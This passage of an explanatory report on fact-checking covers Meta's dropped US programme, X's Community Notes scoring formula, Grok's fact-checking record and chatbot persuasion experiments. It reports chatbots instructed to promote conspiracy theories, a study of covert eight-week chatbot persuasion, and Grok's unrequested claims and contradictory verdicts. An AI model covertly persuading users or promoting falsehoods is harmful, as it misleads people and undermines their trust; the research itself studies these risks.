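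The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. Among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, they reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. MIT Sloan quotes Rand as saying that the researchers didn't see the warnings strengthen false beliefs (a "backfire effect"), even among the participants furthest to the right.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, went further and told people that the fact-checker was biased. They randomly assigned 216 Americans, about half liberal and half conservative, to three groups. One group saw warnings from a "Blue Fact-Checker", described as leaning liberal and often labelling conservative politicians' statements as false. Another saw the same warnings from a "Red Fact-Checker" with the opposite lean,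 and the third saw none. Everyone rated the accuracy of 12 headlines, half of them fake, from 1 to 7.

Participants gave fake headlines that suited their own politics an average rating of 4.24 without a warning, 2.64 with a warning from a fact-checker on their own side, and 2.81 with one from the other side. The difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also saw no backfire effect.

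This suggests that Science Feedback would have lost little by disclosing its reviewers' affiliations at the start. But the study was small, and it represented fact-checkers as coloured icons that participants had no history with. The researchers also chose fake headlines that both left-leaning and right-leaning or centrist fact-checkers had already debunked. People might resist more if a group they had opposed for years contradicted them about abortion.

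Both studies measured whether people believed the headlines, not whether they considered the warnings legitimate. Someone can see a warning, decide the headline is probably wrong, and still think Facebook had no right to add the warning.

### Whom people accept as a judge

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tested legitimacy more directly in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*. In the summer of 2023 they asked 3,000 Americans about imaginary panels that decide whether posts are "harmfully misleading". Participants imagined disagreeing with a panel's decision, then rated the panel from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether it was fair and whether it should have the authority to decide.

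| Who decides | Average legitimacy |
| --- | --- |
| Experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Journalists | 3.72 |
| Three laypeople, balanced by party | 3.61 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

Ordinary people did much better in larger groups. A politically balanced panel of 30 people who had passed a knowledge test and could discuss the case scored 4.15, about the same as the experts. Increasing the panel to 3,000 brought no further benefit.

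Republicans trusted experts less than Democrats did, but still preferred them to a basic panel of laypeople. They rated the best lay panels above the best experts, whereas Democrats did the reverse. Martel and colleagues suggest that Republicans object to who the experts are. They don't seem to object to expertise itself, since they gave lay panels higher ratings when the members had to pass a knowledge test.

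That fits the Live Action case. The senators didn't argue that Grossman knew too little about obstetrics. The study had no panel of experts balanced by viewpoint, the obvious remedy. If Health Feedback had added an obstetrician from Harrison's association, the reviewers would have had to argue about the definition before publishing. The fact-check might have taken longer and been duller, but Live Action would have found it harder to dismiss.

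Explaining a verdict also seems to increase trust in it. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated trustworthiness from 0 to 1. They gave simple warnings 0.59 when these came from experts and 0.57 when they came from ordinary users. Users' notes that explained what was wrong with the post scored 0.63, though Trump supporters trusted them less than Biden supporters did (0.58 against 0.68). The experts' warnings had no explanations, so the study doesn't show that people trust ordinary users more than experts who give their reasons.

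All these ratings come from surveys about hypothetical panels or sample posts. None of the respondents had lost an audience or advertising income because of a ruling.

### Meta's decision of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end the programme in the United States. He cited the political climate after Trump's victory and a wish to return to free expression (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025, *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*). He said the system had reached the point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship", according to Christian Daily's *Meta to remove 'biased' fact-checking with new user-based moderation system*. PBS reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said expert fact-checkers had their own biases and too much content ended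 up under review. Meta would replace the fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system borrowed from X in which users write corrections and the platform shows those that people with differing views rate as helpful.

Live Action's case shows that the complaint about bias has some basis, though the biased reviewers in that case were right about the medicine. The complaint about censorship applies more to Meta than to its fact-checking partners, who never had the power to cut a post's reach. Meta could have kept their labels while dropping the penalties, and it could have required the disclosures whose absence caused so much trouble in 2019.

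Some critics thought Meta was simply positioning itself for the new administration. Zuckerberg's reference to the election makes that plausible, but it doesn't show that his other reasons were insincere. He conceded that the change would probably let more "bad stuff" through. Martel and colleagues question whether even Meta's right-leaning users wanted the change, because the Republicans in their survey preferred experts to basic panels of laypeople.

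Other researchers objected that Meta had treated professional fact-checking and community notes as alternatives when the two are complementary. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that Meta's funding helps fact-checkers keep up with misinformation, and that writers of community notes use fact-checkers' work as a source. These volunteers will therefore have less to cite if professional fact-checkers disappear.

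Meta's decision was likely to do fact-checkers considerable financial damage. According to *Community Notes* (2025), Meta was one of their two largest sources of income in 2024, and about 8% of organisations depended on it almost entirely. In an IFCN survey, 30% expected to publish less because of the decision, 29% expected to cut jobs and 8% thought they might close. These forecasts came from organisations with an obvious interest in the outcome.

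Researchers have measured much less of what happened to Facebook's users. The label experiments suggest that people who no longer see warnings will believe and share more false headlines, but participants saw far more labelled posts than people see in an ordinary feed. Martel still thinks professionals, crowds and AI systems could work well together. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, Glauser (2026) quotes him as saying that there seemed to be "no corporate will to invest heavily" in such systems.

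In April 2025 Meta stopped reducing the reach of fact-checked posts for people in the United States and stopped penalising American accounts for sharing them. It kept its rules for other countries, so a fact-checker's False rating on Rose's video would sharply reduce its audience in Ireland but have no effect on its reach in Texas.

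## Crowd notes and Grok as fact-checkers on X

X, formerly Twitter, offers two ways to fact-check a post without professional fact-checkers. The first is Community Notes, in which users write and approve corrections. Meta borrowed this system when it dropped its American fact-checkers. The second is Grok, an AI chatbot that users have been able to tag since March 2025 to ask whether a post is true. Grok answers in public within minutes, and nobody has to approve the answer first. Elon Musk controls both X and the company that makes Grok.

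### How X decides which notes to show

Twitter started the system in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. A contributor writes a note on a post that seems misleading, and other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An early version required 84% of a note's ratings to be favourable, a target that an organised group could reach without anyone else's support. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula that Twitter adopted instead:

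predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily contributors call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's term. It is high for people who like most notes and low for people who like few.
- iₙ is the note's term, which serves as its helpfulness score.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways.

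The software finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, without being told any rater's party affiliation. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the resulting viewpoint factor closely matches political ideology. The fitting procedure penalises large values of the first three terms five times as heavily as large viewpoint factors. It therefore explains as much approval as it can by shared viewpoint, and a note gets credit only for the approval that remains.

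In the 2022 version, Twitter displayed a note if its score was at least 0.40. Notes scoring −0.08 or less were marked as not helpful, and those in between as needing more ratings. The software calculated the scores twice, the second time leaving out raters whose early ratings had too often disagreed with the first result.

Suppose that someone posts "Abortion is never medically necessary" and contributors propose two notes:

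- **Note A:** "False. Abortion is health care, and people who say this don't care if women die."
- **Note B:** "Doctors sometimes have to end a pregnancy before the fetus can survive, to save the woman's life. Some anti-abortion doctors don't call this abortion."

The same 100 people rate both notes. Eighty lean left, with a viewpoint factor of −1, and 20 lean right, with a factor of +1. The overall mean is 0.2, and all the raters are equally generous, so their individual terms are zero. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0.

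| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 76 of 80 (95%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 2 of 20 (10%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| All raters who found it helpful | 78% | 71% |
| Note's viewpoint factor | −0.425 | 0.025 |
| Note's helpfulness score | 0.325 | 0.525 |
| Result | Not displayed | Displayed |

In this simple case, a note's score is the average of the two groups' approval rates minus the overall mean. Note A scores (0.95 + 0.10) ÷ 2 − 0.2 = 0.325. Putting that back into the formula gives 0.2 + 0.325 + 0.425 = 0.95 for left-leaning raters and 0.2 + 0.325 − 0.425 = 0.10 for right-leaning ones, which matches how they voted. (The penalties would lower both notes' scores very slightly.)

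The left's four-to-one majority makes no difference to the result. On Wikipedia, a camp can win a vote more easily when its opponents leave, but on Community Notes it would still have to persuade some of the opponents who remain, though not most of them. Note A would have passed if six right-leaning raters had liked it instead of two. According to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X has since added a further check that can hold back a note whose early ratings split sharply along ideological lines, even if it has dozens of ratings.

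The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true. If right-leaning raters had disliked Note B as much as Note A, X would have withheld Note B too, even though its medical facts are correct.

### Accuracy and speed

The notes that X displays seem mostly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues run the system at X, but outside researchers did the study. Notes about vaccines are relatively easy to get right, because a volunteer can usually find a large trial or a health agency's page to link to.

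Notes also change what people believe. In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users misleading posts with or without a note. Those who saw notes that the algorithm had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. In an earlier survey, the researchers had compared the 84% rule with the new formula, which requires agreement across viewpoints. The formula's notes did about three percentage points better among Democrats and ten points better among Republicans.

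Wojcik and colleagues found that the notes made people less likely to agree with a post's claim, but had no significant effect on whether they called the post accurate. They suspect that many people accept the correction and still feel that the post "speaks to a larger truth". That seems especially likely for claims tied to people's identity.

Displayed notes also reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced spread by an average of 62%. But most of a post's readers may see it before a note appears. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found that the first displayed note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post in a sample from spring 2025.

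Many posts never get a crowd note. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) blame the formula itself when the subject is divisive. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, based on more than a year of notes data, similarly concludes that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarising posts.

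Even an easily checked claim can go without a note. *Why X's Community Notes is struggling* describes a 2026 rumour that one update of a Los Angeles vote count included no votes for a candidate named Pratt. The county's records contradicted it, and a prosecutor aligned with Donald Trump's movement called it false, but no note appeared. This fails the standard of accuracy on questions that facts can settle, even though X displayed no false note.

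The rating process is also open to manipulation. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the formula treats new raters as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes to show their leanings. Someone who joins to get a note rejected can therefore look like an impartial rater, the kind the system values most. They propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings have tracked the quality of notes. In their tests on widely seen notes, this reached the same accuracy with 26 to 40% fewer ratings.

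CJR's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* gives an example of organised rating. The account Shadow of Ezra posted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, and a note refuting it appeared about three hours after someone proposed it. The account then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful. About a day later, the note lost its "helpful" status. The researchers found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and one other.

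### Whose posts get notes

Many Republicans share Meta's view that professional fact-checkers are biased. In *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) checked whether Republicans are still flagged more often when ordinary users judge the posts. They took 218,382 English notes written between January 2023 and June 2024 that called posts misleading, and inferred the political leanings of the people who wrote the posts.

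Republicans still wrote about two thirds of the posts with displayed notes. Their share was highest for health, at 81%, and lowest for the economy, at 63%. The published paper, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025), puts the ratio at 2.3 to 1 and reports that the number of Republicans on X doesn't fully explain it.

Volunteers choose which posts to write notes on, so left-leaning volunteers could have produced some of this gap by targeting Republicans' posts. If they had done so on weak grounds, a larger share of their notes should have failed to win approval across viewpoints. But 10% of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts won such approval, compared with 7% on Democrats' posts.

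Facebook's fact-checkers may still have been biased, but unequal totals are poor evidence of bias, because a procedure that requires support from both sides also produced unequal totals.

### Asking Grok

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests to fact-check posts on X between February and September 2025. The requests went to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI system that users can also tag, and made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two. Most were about politics, economics and current events. *Fact-check?* found that some users tagged a bot to mock the post's author rather than to resolve a doubt.

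People chose between the bots partly along party lines. Rand writes that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. But users of both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts, which were about twice as likely to be the target of a request. Both bots, including Musk's Grok, also rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often, which matches the volunteers' and professionals' findings about which party shares more falsehoods.

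The researchers also had human fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts.

| Who rated the posts | How often they agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Two human fact-checkers | 64.0% |
| Perplexity and a human fact-checker | 57.7% |
| Grok's replies on X and a human fact-checker | 54.5% |
| Grok-4, used directly instead of through X, and a human fact-checker | 64% |
| Grok and Perplexity, on all posts that both rated | 52.6% |

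Human fact-checkers disagreed with each other about more than a third of the posts, so no bot could have agreed with all of them. Grok's replies on X agreed with fact-checkers less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other, but Grok-4 agreed with them as often. The sample was also small, at a hundred posts. According to *Fact-check?*, a later version of the paper used 188 posts and found almost no difference. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. That version also reduced the count of requests to 1,555,275.

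Grok and Perplexity contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts that both rated, with one calling a claim true and the other calling it false. Glauser reports that the bots also rated as true 21 to 28% of the posts that volunteers had called misleading in community notes. Since displayed notes seem to be mostly accurate, the bots were probably wrong about many of these posts.

### What people do with the answers

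Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X to study what people wanted from it. Users asked it to verify something in 17.8% of the prompts. Requests for general information were twice as common, and people also asked for jokes, arguments and pictures. About 77% of the users in the sample prompted Grok only once.

Grok typically answered in under three minutes, but the median reply had only 44 views and no likes or reposts. A displayed note appears directly under the post, visible to everyone who sees the post. Grok's replies are closer to personal advice, except that they are public and strangers can compare them.

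Only 4.9% of the posts that people had asked Grok about received even a proposed crowd note. When a post eventually got a displayed note, someone had usually asked Grok about it first.

Grok may also be drawing volunteers away from Community Notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that projected participation in Community Notes if Grok had never launched. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes. They suggest that people may use the bots instead of notes, but don't claim to have shown that Grok caused the drop.

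That caution seems right, since a projection can't separate Grok's effect from that of anything else that changed that spring. Bobek and colleagues also found that posts with more Grok prompts were neither more nor less likely to get a displayed note. Grok could still have discouraged volunteers in general without affecting the posts people asked it about.

### What happens when people know it is Grok

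Renault and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans to see whether AI fact-checks change minds. They showed participants fact-checks written by the bots and measured how accurate participants' beliefs were and whether knowing which AI system had written the fact-check mattered.

The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional ones do in similar studies. Telling people that a fact-check came from Perplexity didn't make their reactions partisan, but Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when they learned that one came from Grok. Rand adds that trust in Grok is highly polarised. Given who uses Grok, it was presumably Democrats who discounted its answers.

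Other experiments suggest that a political label by itself has little effect. In Lee and colleagues' study of "Blue" and "Red" fact-checkers, people accepted corrections from the other side almost as readily as from their own. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent* (2026) found that whether people saw a chatbot as politically on their side didn't change how well it reduced trust in false headlines. Republicans also don't seem to object to AI as such. USAPP's *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) reports that fact-check labels worked especially well on them when the fact-checker was an AI.

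The most likely explanation is that people already have an opinion of Grok. Unlike an invented fact-checker, it has a track record and an owner, Elon Musk, who is one of Donald Trump's best-known supporters. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* describes earlier incidents in which Grok made unrequested claims about the persecution of white people and expressed scepticism about the Holocaust. People who remember those incidents have a reason beyond partisanship to distrust its later answers. The experiment compared only two AI systems, so it can't separate the effect of Musk's reputation from that of Grok's.

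A fact-checker's reputation can affect how people receive a sound verdict. Mantzarlis (2026) notes in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that Grok still relies on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has disparaged. A Democrat who dismisses an answer because it comes from Grok may therefore be dismissing a summary of a Reuters article.

Even disclosing Grok's name made reactions more partisan, which is also a problem for the norm of open procedure. Hiding the name might get more corrections accepted, but people would then be trusting a fact-checker they might have rejected if they had known it was Grok. That trust is a poor basis for legitimacy, and it would probably not last once people found out.

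Distrust can also protect people when the answer is wrong. In the 2026 experiment on chatbots' perceived politics, wrong and inconclusive answers also significantly changed people's trust in news.

### Errors in wars and breaking news

Grok has been least reliable on unfolding events. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, captioned as Tel Aviv's, got more than 6.8 million views on X. According to DFRLab, which investigates disinformation, users tagged Grok under the video 353 times and Grok replied 312 times.

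Grok's answers contradicted each other, sometimes within the same minute. Some called the video fake, while others said it showed real damage in Tel Aviv, Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also said the footage contained the words "Beirut Airport", but the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Before a community note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies said the damage at Tel Aviv's airport was real.

This plainly fails the standard of treating like cases alike, since the cases were identical. Researchers could detect it only because the replies were public.

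Grok's replies improved once the note was up. It started citing the note within about a minute and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though it still occasionally called the footage real. So Grok works better when volunteers have already checked a claim, and if it does discourage them, it will lose one of its better sources.

Grok was consistent about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent. DFRLab also examined more than 170 of its replies on that subject, and in all of them Grok said it couldn't verify the claim. That was a good answer, and it suggests that declining to give a verdict is sometimes the most accurate response available during a war. Grok went wrong on the airport video by giving verdicts on footage it couldn't identify.

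Newer versions of Grok still make factual errors. In March 2026 Mantzarlis listed false statements by Grok about the Bondi Beach attack in Australia, the killing of Alex Pretti and American strikes on Iran. He advises against relying on it for fast-moving news, but thinks its answers may be right more often than wrong overall and tend to improve with time. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during that year's Middle East conflict, Grok sometimes missed manipulated images and at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers.

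### AI that writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose community notes, which they can write quickly, while human contributors still decide which ones to display. Li and Bakker tested this system from November 2025 to January 2026 with their own AI writer, which searched the web and X for evidence and wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

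X displayed 18% of the human-written notes and 13% of the AI's, but the comparison disadvantaged the AI. X gave it access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when both humans and the AI wrote notes on the same post, the human note usually came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI's notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. They also modelled the individual ratings, counting helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The AI's advantage was about 0.10 among neutral raters and nearly as large among left-leaning ones, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The description "better across the political spectrum" is therefore technically true but overstates the AI's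 advantage among right-leaning raters. The AI did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

The raters could see that an AI had written these notes, and the tags they chose suggest they found its language more neutral and its sources better. But they rated the notes for helpfulness, and Li and Bakker didn't separately check whether the notes were true.

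AI writers' output has grown quickly since. R Street counted 31,464 AI notes between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of the total, and X displayed them at more than double the rate of human notes. By June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, X's own AI writer was producing 52% of all displayed notes. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human notes. The number of notes displayed each day had risen by 86% since AI writers started, more than offsetting any drop caused by Grok's chatbot.

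A mistaken note can spread even if human contributors don't approve it. In October 2025, someone proposed a note saying that a news clip of a large protest in Boston was really from 2017. The note was wrong, and contributors never approved it. But CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots of the draft spread, and that Senator Ted Cruz relied on them for a post he later deleted.

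X's writer is also very good at predicting which notes contributors will like, because its developers trained it on contributors' past ratings. It drops drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, and can withdraw a proposed note after as few as three ratings. This saves volunteers' time and probably encourages calm wording like Note B's. It also makes the writer more likely to abandon accurate notes that one side is bound to dislike, and the formula was already weakest on those notes.

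The AI note writer runs on versions of Grok. X labels its notes as AI-generated on contributors' rating form and on each note's details page. A Democrat who would discount a reply from Grok may therefore accept a correction written by a Grok model if they have seen only that people with different views found it helpful.

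## Experiments in which chatbots contradict what people believe

Community notes and Grok's replies mostly correct something people have just read. Changing a belief someone has held for years should be harder, and many psychologists thought evidence was nearly useless against conspiracy theories. In their view, such theories satisfy needs, such as the need for certainty or control, so believers find ways to dismiss whatever contradicts them. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested that idea with a chatbot and 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

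### The 2024 experiments

Participants first described the theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, condensed this into a single statement, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot over about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the chatbot had instructions to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong, and it had access to their evidence and rating. A control group discussed an unrelated topic. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

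In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. Both amount to a drop of about 20% from where people started. The researchers found no significant rebound when they contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months.

The chatbot more often made people less sure of the theory than persuaded them it was false. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, so nearly three quarters still thought the theory at least as likely to be true as false.

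The effect was smaller among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. Their belief fell by 5.8 points more than the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect on them could be trivial or close to the average. People who distrusted AI or institutions also changed their beliefs less.

In June 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers about problems with its data. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In the corrected archive that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September, the main analyses include 2,044 people and the estimate is still about 20%. The figures above come from the original paper, so the corrected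 ones may differ slightly.

The main result appears to hold. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced it in two experiments at Dartmouth College. This replication is particularly useful because many of the other follow-ups share authors with the original. One of those follow-ups, reported in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026), found that chatbots can also counter conspiracy theories that are still emerging, when there is less evidence to cite.

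### Facts do most of the work

A chatbot might change minds because it has good evidence, seems impartial, or is patient and polite. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
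| --- | --- |
| Same design as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse. The chatbot still told people that their theory was false, but then used analogies, stories and appeals to feelings, usually asking them to think about the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11. In the other versions, someone who doubted the moon landing might learn that a rod along the top of the Apollo flag held it out.

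The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so being warm or appearing neutral may still help a little. Because the no-facts instruction ruled out both evidence and counterargument, the result shows that they matter together but not how much each contributes.

A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single message written for that participant, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. The researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect.

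That message still responded to the participant's own reasons, which probably matters for conspiracy theories because people's reasons vary. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that 60 per cent of the claims people made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory came from only one participant each, so a standard rebuttal would have missed most of them. Tailoring seems less important for ordinary political views. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring nor interaction persuaded people much more than a single generic message.

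The speed at which chatbots produce facts may also explain why they beat skilled human persuaders. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

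### Knowing that the source is an AI

The evidence is mostly against the idea that people defer to chatbots because they think a machine has no agenda. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment by Esther Boissin and others in which belief fell by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Costello and colleagues also pooled three experiments of their own and found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs somewhat more, but people with low trust still moved by about 10.7 points.

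Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, describes a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which ordinary policy messages were also equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert. An AI label may still affect how willing people are to listen. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to an opposing political message if they thought an AI had written it.

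All of this concerns AI in general, and a chatbot with a political reputation, such as Grok, can still divide people by party.

Disclosing a chatbot's aim also seems to make it only slightly less persuasive. Participants who were warned about the attempt to persuade them moved by 9.1 points instead of 10.9, a difference that could easily be chance. The true reduction could be as large as six points, but even then the chatbot would have had some effect. A developer who wants to correct false beliefs therefore has no strong practical reason to hide the chatbot's aim.

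### Wrong and unsure verdicts

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true and half false. Some participants saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, some saw fact-checks by humans and some saw none. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed.

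Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't raise it, although ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines.

ChatGPT's verdicts on the true headlines mostly explain the result. It confirmed only three of the 20, called four false and was unsure about the other 13. Human fact-checks helped mainly by making people more willing to believe true headlines, but ChatGPT rarely confirmed that those headlines were true.

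Some of ChatGPT's answers also made readers' beliefs less accurate. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when it gave an unsure answer. The unsure answers often said that something was possible before stating that ChatGPT had no information, which some readers probably took as partial confirmation. But ChatGPT gave unsure answers about only two false headlines and wrong answers about only four true ones, so these results depend heavily on a few examples.

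These experiments still complicate the case for abstention, because an honest "I don't know" about a factual claim can leave people more likely to believe something false, depending on how the chatbot phrases it. An answer that began with "I have no evidence for this" might have worked better.

The model was ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old and had no information about many recent events. Fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate in 2025, so the failure to help was probably due to the older model. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but their wrong verdicts should still cause the same harm.

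DeVerna later led a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory, on a scale where 1 means matching PolitiFact's six ratings perfectly. The best score rose to 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, but those summaries came close to giving the models the answers. The models tested predate the ones available in late 2026.

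A friendly manner can make a chatbot's mistakes more dangerous. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more if it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong".

Chatbots can also mislead people when instructed to. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. The chatbot argued against the theory with some participants and for it with others, and it moved average belief substantially in both directions. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative, which is a problem for anyone who judges answers by whether people approve of them.

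The chatbot was much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. A later correction could also undo the chatbot's effect on people's beliefs.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A chatbot's owner could also try to change people's views without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service to test this. They chose universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, as the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about money and jobs.

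Participants used the service for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

- **Hidden argument.** The chatbot argued against the participant's existing view of basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation.
- **One open conversation.** Participants used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.
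- **Control.** Participants used the ordinary chatbot throughout.

The hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers usually differ. The open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden argument shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

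In the hidden campaign, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject came up, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing may also explain some of the gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, when it was probably strongest. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the hidden argument's effect was 0.099, almost three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't establish a cause. But they also tested a chatbot that presented social media favourably, and its effect shrank from 0.168 to 0.101 over three weeks.

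Compared with the control group, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it. A company whose chatbot tried harder to persuade people would presumably lose more users.

These results are reassuring about a chatbot that brings up politics in a conversation about household budgets, but less so when a user asks, "Is abortion wrong?" In that case the user has raised the topic, and a slanted answer could take up the whole conversation. Such conversations seem to be rare, since abortion came up in only 0.04% of those on the researchers' service, but the people who have them may be making a decision.

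### A label, an argument and a hidden nudge

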